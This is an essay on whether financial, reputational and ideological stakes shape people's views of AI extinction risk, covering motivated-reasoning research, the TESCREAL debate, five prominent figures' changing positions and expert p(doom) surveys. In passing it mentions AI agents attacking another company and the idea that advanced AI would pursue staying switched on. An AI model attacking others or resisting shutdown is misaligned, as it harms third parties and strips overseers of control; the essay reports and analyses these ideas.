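Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google made her famous, which helped her raise money for her research institute, DAIR. But she could not have counted on that, and most people who lose a job this way do not go on to found an institute. Colleagues who stayed at Google will have noticed the risk to their own jobs, and some probably chose safer topics. The ethics research that companies publish is therefore likely to be milder than what their researchers think.

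### How much less the critics have at stake

Academic AI ethics critics can reply to people who question their motives that they have far less money at stake than the people they criticise. DAIR's grant from Humanity AI is a third of what OpenAI awarded its average employee in stock in 2025. Dario Amodei's shares in Anthropic, valued at the offer price, were worth about 40,000 times as much as the grant.

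Bender, Calo and Narayanan are professors who would keep their salaries even if foundations stopped funding work on AI. Gebru and Hanna have less financial security because they work for DAIR, which depends on grants. The computer scientists among these critics could probably earn much more at an AI lab.

These critics' modest funding is a good answer to the charge that they are in it for the money, but a weaker answer to the charge of motivated reasoning, which doesn't need large sums. Debaters leaned towards the side they had drawn by lot even though they had only a trophy to win. A researcher can be as attached to a $500,000 institute she built herself as an executive is to his shares, and may find it just as hard to notice evidence that she has misjudged what AI can do.

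## Reputation, ideology and the people who changed position

A person who has argued in public for years that AI will kill everyone, or that it can't, has something to lose by changing her mind, even if she owns no shares and needs no grants. She attracted her readers with that opinion, and some of them will leave if she drops it.

### How a public commitment becomes a stake

Suppose a newsletter writer has 5,000 subscribers who each pay $80 a year, mostly because they enjoy her arguments that AI is overhyped. If she admits she was wrong and 40% of them cancel, she loses $160,000 a year, and probably some friends and speaking invitations. She risks much less by keeping her change of mind to herself.

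Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares committed themselves unusually firmly in September 2025, when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. They would find it hard to retreat gradually from that title. If Soares lowered his estimate of the risk to 30%, he would still be more worried than most lab executives, but reviewers would report that he had abandoned his book. MIRI, the charity where both men work, would have to explain the change to its donors.

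Events are unlikely to force such a retreat, however, because the claim is about what happens after somebody builds a superintelligence. Years without a disaster before then don't contradict it. Only a superintelligence that left people alone would clearly refute it, and the book's reputation would matter to few people by then.

The sceptic Gary Marcus took a bigger risk with his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which appeared eight months before ChatGPT. Critics have quoted the title back at him as new models have come out. He replies that he meant the technique would stay unreliable, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus will give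 $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. The money matters less than the fact that both men agreed in advance on what would count as being wrong.

Publishing a p(doom) probably makes small revisions easier and large ones more embarrassing. Someone who has published 20% can move to 15% without looking foolish, but she can't move to 5% without anybody noticing, as she could if she had only called the risk "serious".

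Some people gain an audience by changing sides. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* recounts how the philosopher Émile Torres was a longtermist before deciding that the ideology was deeply harmful. Torres is now one of its best-known critics. A complete convert offers new allies inside knowledge and a good story, while someone who moves halfway disappoints old readers and has less to offer new ones. As a result, people's public opinions may be more extreme than their private ones.

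Yudkowsky himself changed his position greatly before he was famous. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* reports that in 2001 he created a mailing list whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI begins to redesign itself. He can't have adopted his present view to please the readers of a book he wrote two decades later, but those readers may make it harder for him to give up.

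### Identity-protective reasoning

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has studied a related pressure in politics. He thinks that some factual beliefs become badges of group membership, and that people unconsciously judge evidence in ways that let them keep those beliefs. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) quotes his reasoning that an ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change does no harm to the climate, but may lose her friends' trust, or even work, if she disagrees with them about it.

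Kahan and three colleagues described their best-known experiment in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of 298 people who used the cream, 223 got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it. The cream seems to work if one compares 223 with 107, but only 75% of its users got better, against 84% of the others. Other participants saw the same numbers as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers switched the labels at random, so the right answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it didn't.

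People who were good with numbers did better at interpreting data about a skin cream. When the data were about gun control, they did better only if the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Journalists took this to mean that intelligence makes partisans worse.

Later studies have mostly not supported that conclusion. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political issues. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped just as much when it didn't. Among the earlier attempts by other teams that they list, one reproduced Kahan's result, six failed to and three had mixed results. *Motivated reasoning about climate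 change and the influence of Numeracy* also reports a bias towards welcome answers. More numerate participants showed less of this bias on one measure, and the results on the other were inconclusive.

Even the 9.3 points may not all come from group loyalty. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that people's politics usually match what they already believed about the facts, and it can be reasonable to distrust data that surprises them. Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs and still found a gap of about 8 points, close to the 7-point gap between debaters randomly assigned to their sides.

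Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also argue that Kahan's explanation doesn't involve motivated reasoning. In his account, a numerate person who dislikes the obvious answer does the division and finds the right one, while a person who likes the obvious answer stops there. Neither misjudges the evidence she examines. An AI safety researcher could easily do something similar by searching for mistakes in every paper that reports a low risk but accepting alarming papers after a quick read. She could be right about every mistake she found and still end up with a lopsided view of the risk.

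It is therefore reasonable to expect people in the AI debate to be modestly biased towards their own side too, but not to assume that cleverer people are more biased. Dissenters may risk more socially in this debate than in these experiments, because many people in AI safety work with, live with and take money from others who share their views.

### How ideologies make some answers easier to accept

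An ideology affects which claims seem plausible or important to someone, so it can influence her view of AI even if nobody would punish her for changing her mind.

Longtermism mostly affects how much importance people give to extinction risk. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, on a simple utilitarian view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. A ten-year pause in AI development is trivial by comparison. A longtermist can therefore support a pause without thinking extinction likely, but has a strong reason to want AI eventually, since a permanent ban might also deprive humanity of most of its future.

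Accelerationists tend to believe that markets and new technology solve the problems they create. AI that could kill everyone before anybody had time to correct the mistake would be an enormous exception, so they find it easier to conclude that the danger is imaginary. Marc Andreessen argues roughly this in his manifesto. But some accelerationists have no special attachment to biological humans and would accept machines as successors, so they don't need to deny that AI might replace humanity.

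Many AI ethics critics draw on critical social theory, which explains social problems in terms of who holds power and who benefits. From that point of view, a story in which software seizes control looks like a way to draw attention away from the executives who own it. Yet the same theory could support alarm about AI, because it predicts that companies competing for profit will neglect safety. Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

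### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and Torres think that longtermists and accelerationists have much more in common than either group would admit. In a 2024 paper, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern enhancing humans, settling space or creating superhuman minds. Rationalism here refers to the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

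According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism and that the other movements grew out of it. They say the eugenicists' contempt for supposedly less intelligent people survives in the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task. They see the promised paradise and the feared apocalypse as alike because both make AGI the most important project in the world. In their view, talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while harming workers and users. A page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's remark that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

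Ozy Brennan replied in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people would find odd, including that the future will soon become very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections that a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven ideas as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't count.

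Brennan also argues that the main disagreement is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who saw no danger in AI would find that very alarming. Longtermists worry more about AI because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. This is a good reply, though a critic could answer that years in a community that constantly discusses AI might raise a person's estimate of the risk.

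The history of eugenics doesn't help anyone estimate p(doom), though it may reveal something about the people who discuss it. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which is better and doesn't depend on that history. They say nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. Many safety researchers would agree and would see this as a reason for alarm.

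The critique is right that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share an interest, since both would lose credibility if AI turned out to be only about as important as the spreadsheet. But that interest can't explain why Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone and Andreessen expects it to save lives.

In the Salon article, Torres complains that the people who warn about AGI have done more than anyone to build it, which is easier to check. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010 at a conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the conference, and Thiel put $1.85 million into Hassabis and Legg's new company, DeepMind. In 2011 Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". Torres thinks such people should not advise governments. The history is also consistent with a selection effect, since people who thought early on that AI would be very powerful were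 likely both to fear it and to want to build it.

### Five people before and after

If stakes strongly affect what people say, their statements should change when their stakes do. Four prominent people have changed jobs, founded companies or seen their companies grow enormously. Yoshua Bengio is a useful comparison because he changed his view without any of these things happening to him.

| Person | Change in stake | Predicted change | Actual change |
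|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | More alarm | More alarm, beginning before he left |
| Elon Musk | Founded xAI in 2023 | Less support for rules that bind xAI | Kept warning, and supported some rules |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold from 2023 to 2025 | Less support for strict rules | Less support in 2025, more in 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Left Meta around the end of 2025 to run his own company | Little change on extinction | Little change |
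| Yoshua Bengio | None comparable in 2023 | None | Much more alarm |

In 2015, while working at Google, Geoffrey Hinton told *The New Yorker* that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but did not expect human-level AI before 2070. In March 2023 he told CBS that it might take 20 years or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He resigned from Google the next month. In late 2024 he put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

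He changed his mind before he left the company, and that was one of his reasons for leaving. He said he had come to believe, because of recent models, that digital minds might learn better than brains, since many copies of a model can share what each has learned. His new position also fits his incentives, because criticising AI is easier for someone who no longer works for an AI company. But his departure probably explains how often he speaks about the danger better than why he believes in it.

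Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI four months later, as Torres points out. He had already registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared. The proposed six-month pause applied to models more powerful than GPT-4. It would have delayed OpenAI but barely affected xAI, which had no model.

After launching xAI, Musk said he would still pause the most advanced AI if he could, but didn't think a pause was realistic. In August 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, even though it would have covered xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. His support is better evidence of sincerity than the letter, though he was also suing OpenAI at the time. In September 2026 he and Altman quickly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Musk has called AI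 a threat to humanity since 2014, before he co-founded OpenAI, and has kept saying so whether or not he was building AI himself.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Salon also quotes his joke that year that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", but leaves out the second half, that there would be great companies in the meantime.

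Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous". In those two years, OpenAI's valuation rose from about $29 billion to $300 billion. His change of position fits the prediction better than the other cases do, although he reportedly owns no OpenAI shares directly.

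He then moved the other way, writing in September 2026, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and saying OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). OpenAI was more valuable than ever, so based on its valuation alone, we would have expected the opposite. But *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed its flotation to 2027. That gave him less reason to worry about investors that autumn. Agreeing with a rival's essay also committed him to very little.

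While at Meta, Yann LeCun called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He still isn't worried now that he runs his own company. Strict rules would hurt both companies, so his move is weak evidence on whether self-interest explains his view of extinction risk.

In February 2023, Yann LeCun called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, while Meta, his employer, was investing heavily in them. His new company is developing an alternative, so this opinion now helps him raise money, though he plainly held it before then.

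Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had long thought human-level AI was at least decades away. In 2023 he shortened his forecast to between five and 20 years, signed the pause letter and began warning about extinction. He kept the same job and gained no obvious financial reason for alarm. He has said he ignored such warnings earlier partly because he wanted to feel good about his work, a rare admission of motivated reasoning from someone of his standing.

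Bengio acquired a stake afterwards, when he launched LawZero in June 2025. The safety nonprofit has about $30 million from donors to develop AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. In January 2026 he said he had become much more optimistic, largely because of that research. He may be right, but the conclusion is also convenient for him as head of the nonprofit.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and saw the same new models in early 2023. Hinton, who worked at a technology company, and Bengio, who did not, both became alarmed. LeCun did not become alarmed, either while he was at Meta or after he left. Their positions seem to depend more on how they judged the models than on who employed them.

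### Who revised their claims in 2025 and 2026

Lab leaders' changes of position were the most visible. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, describes three chief executives calling for a slowdown within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei, who in 2023 had seen little point in a pause, cited new evidence as his reason. None of the three said that his own company should stop.

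Some safety campaigners have made their forecasts less alarming. Daniel Kokotajlo led the forecast *AI 2027*, which made him famous for predicting superintelligence within a few years. In November 2025 he said progress had been somewhat slower than in that scenario and moved his own estimate to around 2030. Headline writers mocked him for the change, which slightly hurt his reputation. He still holds that superintelligence is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their conclusion or their demand for a halt.

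David Sacks, an accelerationist, said in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no single model had improved itself and left the rest behind. A year later he made a small concession on policy, saying that some rules for true frontier companies could be reasonable, but he conceded nothing about extinction.

The ethics critics have changed their public positions least. Emily Bender's complaint in November 2026 was much the same as in her 2025 book, and Gebru still called existential risk overblown that autumn. Present harms didn't disappear as models improved, so the critics had no need to revise that part of their case, but their claim that the products don't work is harder to defend.

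The people whose book titles make the most absolute claims have changed their conclusions least, as we would expect if committing to a view publicly gives people a stake in keeping it. But people who choose such titles are presumably more certain to begin with, and would probably have changed their views less anyway.

### What five cases can show

Evidence, politics and money often change together. Altman turned against licensing between his two Senate appearances, and any of several changes in that period could have been the reason. OpenAI's valuation rose tenfold, a president who disliked AI regulation replaced one who had ordered some, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. People had also used ChatGPT for two more years without a catastrophe.

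In September 2026, an executive who wanted to please the White House would have kept quiet about AI risk. The Times of Israel reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. But OpenAI's agents had recently attacked another company, and a chief executive in that position might back a slowdown because he was frightened, because he wanted to look responsible, or both.

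The more ambiguous a prediction is, the easier it is to match by chance. If five people each became more or less alarmed at random, all five would match a prediction about 3% of the time. But if three of them had stakes that could explain a change in either direction, only the other two would have to match by luck, which would happen 25% of the time. This risk is most obvious with Musk, because his stake in xAI could explain either change.

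These five are also famous, several of them for changing their minds or refusing to. Many researchers who left labs in the same years said nothing memorable, and nobody profiles them. A better test would be to take everyone who joined or left a frontier lab in a particular year, record what they had already said about the danger, and write down which way their views are predicted to shift before looking at what they said next.

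Bengio's case shows that a leading researcher can become much more alarmed about AI without a financial reason. Altman's shows that a chief executive's support for regulation can fall as his company grows, and then recover while the company is worth more than ever.

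## Whether experts' risk estimates follow their employers and interests

Five famous people are too few to show how strongly stakes affect a whole profession. Surveys cover thousands of researchers, most of whom have never taken a public position on AI risk that would be embarrassing to retract. If stakes strongly affect what experts believe, researchers with different employers should give noticeably different estimates of the risk.

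If experts' risk estimates follow their interests, industry researchers should worry less than academics, because shares and career prospects give most people at AI companies a reason to prefer a low estimate. Staff at safety nonprofits should worry more than either group. Safety teams inside the labs have reasons to lean both ways, so almost any estimate from them would fit the hypothesis. AI ethics critics should rate extinction as unlikely and present harms as serious, and venture investors should play down both. But most surveys have gone to people who publish technical papers, few of whom are critics or investors.

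Anonymous respondents gain little by lying, so these surveys mainly test whether people's sincere beliefs tend to favour their own interests. They are a poor test of whether people tailor what they say publicly to serve those interests.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed a survey invitation to people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, 15% of those with working addresses. The researchers offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be more likely than others to accept.

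In one survey, 1,321 of the respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median was 5% for both industry and academic respondents.

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task. The median industry researcher gave 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, and the median academic gave 10%. Both gave 5% to an extremely bad one. Working in industry may make people expect slightly more benefit, but it doesn't seem to make them expect less danger.

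The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI did not differ by employer, but it did differ by where respondents had studied and how the question was worded. It was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. A separate group of 661 people estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same disaster, and their median was 10%, five points higher than for the original question. Yet losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall.

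Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or, as Grace and colleagues point out, people may think about it a lot because they are already worried. Two of the paper's tables also conflict on this comparison. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. In the other, the same group's median for that outcome is 5%, which would mean that at least half gave it 5% or less.

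Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey, and AI Impacts focuses on this kind of risk. Both would find a high risk estimate useful. However, the researchers registered their analysis in advance and found no sign that non-response had distorted the results much. AI Impacts does not seem to have published a newer version of the survey, so these answers predate the alarming incidents of 2026.

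### Field's survey of safety researchers, academics and engineers

A smaller survey reported safety researchers' answers separately from everyone else's. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

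| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

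Academics and industry engineers gave similar answers, and the small differences between them showed no consistent pattern. The engineers were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but they were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. If they had wanted to protect their companies' products from delays, they should have been the most likely to call it that.

The groups were small. The decimals in the averages are consistent with about seven safety researchers, 14 people in industry and 55 academics. Chance could easily explain a difference of 0.3 points between academics and engineers, but it is an unlikely explanation for the 1.7-point difference between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated.

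However, most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge AI safety fellowship, where Field was also based, so selection alone could have produced the gap.

Field also tested how well respondents knew some AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue certain common subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts.

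People seldom study a field they consider mistaken. A doctor who thinks homeopathy is worthless probably can't define its terms, and researchers who don't know the terms used in AI safety may likewise have already dismissed the field. But familiarity with instrumental convergence is a better test than familiarity with most jargon, because the concept is a large part of the argument for worrying about AI. A researcher who has never come across it may have missed the argument rather than rejected it.

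### Confidence in AI companies

Experts' answers do differ by employer when they are asked about companies. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American experts in late 2024. Pew found them among authors and presenters at 21 conferences on business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

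The 21-point gap between company and university experts is hard to dismiss, and it goes in the direction we would expect if experts' stakes influenced their answers. But company staff also know more about how carefully companies work, and people who distrust companies are more likely to stay at a university. On another question, the gap between the sexes was larger, with 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expecting AI to be good for the United States. If the two sectors employ different proportions of women, part of the gap between them may be due to sex rather than employer.

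Confidence in companies is also a poor proxy for p(doom), because a professor can think that firms are careless with personal data and still dismiss the risk of extinction. Pew had too few respondents from nonprofits to report their views separately, so the survey offers no evidence about the safety camp.

### Audiences that chose to be there

The highest estimates come from people who chose to attend a talk on the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls of the audience taken before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both polls. Respondents answered a question that closely followed the AI Impacts wording, but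 were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded.

The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk and between 60% and 80% afterwards. The average rose by only about six points, and most people did not change their answer. Those who had known little about the subject changed their answers the most. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried.

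The people who came to hear Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were mostly not AI researchers and had no obvious financial reason for alarm. Before he spoke, their median risk estimate was about ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The extra wording in the question and two years of AI progress might account for some of the difference, but much of it probably arose because people already worried about AI were more likely to attend.

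Before the talk, familiarity with the subject did not predict worry in this group, unlike in the two surveys of researchers. Perhaps those who came knowing little about the subject were already anxious.

Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have given the answers they thought he wanted. The poll is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive his arguments are. Its only comparison by employer, between 25 people at universities and 64 others, showed no significant difference.

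Professional groups can be self-selected in the same way. Epoch AI describes a forecasting survey whose respondents were, roughly speaking, junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% put it at 10% or more. A journalist could cite either group as "AI experts", and readers would get a very different impression of the field depending on which one was cited.

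### Forecasting panels and tournaments

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts for predictions about AI about once a month. It pays them to take part and awards prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

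The experts' forecasts hardly depended on where they worked. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone. Industry staff did not consistently expect faster progress than economists, although people often assume they do.

But those questions were about how quickly AI would improve and spread, not how dangerous it was. The policy group also combined people with opposite stakes, including staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, and of AI Now, whose funders care mainly about present harms. Even if they disagreed strongly, their average answer could be close to everybody else's.

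In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. The published results do not break these answers down by employer. They suggest that much of the disagreement about danger is disagreement about speed, because the same experts' median estimate was five times as high when they were told to assume rapid progress.

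The institute had also run a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A sceptic would point out that many of the experts had built careers on alarm about AI, while the superforecasters had little to gain from it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism event, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A safety researcher would answer that superforecasters know less about AI and have practised on questions that resolve within a year or two.

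In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. After the discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The worried participants were all specialists and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, so the estimates differed with profession as well as with stakes.

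### Whose forecasts have been accurate

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction, but some predictions about AI's abilities and revenue can now be checked. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these predictions. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and their predictions were too low. AI experts' predictions were closer but also too low. Company leaders were the most accurate, though slightly too optimistic.

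Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the institute's panel predicted AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030. It had scored 94% by September 2026.

The leaders of AI companies had the most money at stake and made the best predictions. They gain when investors expect rapid progress, but anyone who had heavily discounted their forecasts for that reason would have done worse than someone who believed them. They also know what their companies are about to release, which helps them on questions that resolve within 18 months.

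Todd did not score forecasts of catastrophe, and a chief executive who correctly predicts his own revenue has not shown that he can judge whether his product might kill people. The results are still indirectly relevant to the tournament, where superforecasters gave very low estimates of extinction. If they did so partly because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise those estimates. Todd also has a stake, since he has long encouraged people to take fast AI progress seriously. But his own forecast for FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was 32%, so the scoring doesn't make him look very accurate.

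### Why an employer is a poor measure of a stake

Money could still affect experts' risk estimates even though the medians in the AI Impacts survey match. "Industry" includes people who use AI to design drugs, detect fraud or steer cars, and most of them probably hold no shares in a frontier lab. A law that stopped OpenAI's next model might not cost them anything. Some academics, however, advise AI companies or own part of a startup.

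Suppose 300 of the 1,321 people who answered the extinction question worked in industry, and 30 of them held frontier-lab shares. If owning shares had lowered each of those 30 estimates by five percentage points, the industry average would have fallen by half a point. Individual answers varied so much that chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap between groups of this size, so the survey would have missed the effect.

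Two groups can give very different answers and still have the same median. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 49 answer 1%, 20 answer 5% and 31 answer 30%, while in another, 31 answer 1%, 20 answer 5% and 49 answer 30%. The median is 5% in both, but the means are about 11% and 16%, and the second group has many more people who are seriously worried. Real answers are spread out like this too. In the AI Impacts survey, between 41% and 51% of those who answered a question about extinction put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording.

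The people with the largest stakes are also the least likely to reply to surveys. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of those the Forecasting Research Institute first set out to survey, but only 8% of those who answered. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on its full list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 11% of the policy specialists. Only 20 of the 339 panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel offers $2,000 for a year of surveys, which is a small incentive for somebody with $1.5 million in new stock. Lab staff may also worry about breaking confidentiality rules.

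People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 28% of respondents compared with 14% of the original list. Murphy and colleagues defined such ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Lab staff were underrepresented, so the researchers gave them more weight and effective altruists less, and the main results barely changed. That is reassuring about forecasts of progress, but weighting works only if the lab employees who replied think like those who didn't, and nobody knows whether they do.

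Measures that protect survey respondents, such as anonymity, can make it harder to tell whether experts' risk estimates follow their employers' interests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave each more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Some panellists may have worked for organisations with an interest in the answer. According to the University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, the team collected answers anonymously over three rounds and published only combined results to limit the influence of individual interests.

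Keeping panellists anonymous does not prevent motivated reasoning or selection bias. The published results combine the panellists' estimates, so outsiders can't check whether they followed their interests.

### How different causes produce the same survey result

A single survey of lab employees could not explain why their beliefs differ from outsiders', even if everyone answered and it recorded their shares exactly. Suppose outsiders put the risk of catastrophe at 10% on average, and lab employees publicly put it at 5%. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the same employees at different times. The numbers are invented.

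| Average estimate | Selection | Motivated reasoning | Strategic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| In private, before joining the lab | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| In private, after three years | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| In public, after three years | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| In private, after selling their shares | 5% | Between 5% and 10% | 10% |

A survey that published experts' names would find a risk estimate of 5% whether the cause was strategic speech, selection or motivated reasoning. An anonymous survey would reveal strategic speech, but it couldn't distinguish selection from motivated reasoning, because it would find 5% under both. Nearly all surveys of AI experts are anonymous.

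The effects can also cancel out. Suppose outsiders put the risk at 10%, and a lab attracts people who put it at 20%. If holding shares gradually lowers the employees' estimates to 10%, a survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though the shares had halved the employees' estimates. This could plausibly happen at Anthropic, which recruits people who are worried about AI and pays them in stock. Resignations can also affect the comparison. If the employees who become most alarmed leave, the lab's average estimate will fall even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

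### A study that could separate them

A better study would begin before people had a stake in the debate. Researchers could recruit a few thousand doctoral students in machine learning, ask them how likely several precisely defined disasters are, and ask again each year wherever they went to work. They would need to keep following people who left a lab, since their views may have changed most.

Each year participants would also report, in broad bands, the value of their shares in each AI company and how much they could sell. Those at nonprofits would report how much of their salary came from safety funders, and academics would report grants, consulting and book contracts. Researchers could then compare people who have $3 million at stake with people who have nothing at stake, instead of relying on the crude comparison between industry and academia.

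Following the same people over time also makes small effects easier to detect. Individual estimates of extinction risk in the AI Impacts survey have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so a single survey would need about 920 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference between them. If people's answers in successive years were correlated at 0.9, about 180 people in each group would be enough to detect a three-point difference in how much the groups had changed.

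People choose their jobs, so a change in an expert's risk estimates after joining a lab might still have another cause. Researchers could compare new employees with applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed an offer, since both groups wanted the job but only the employees received shares in the lab.

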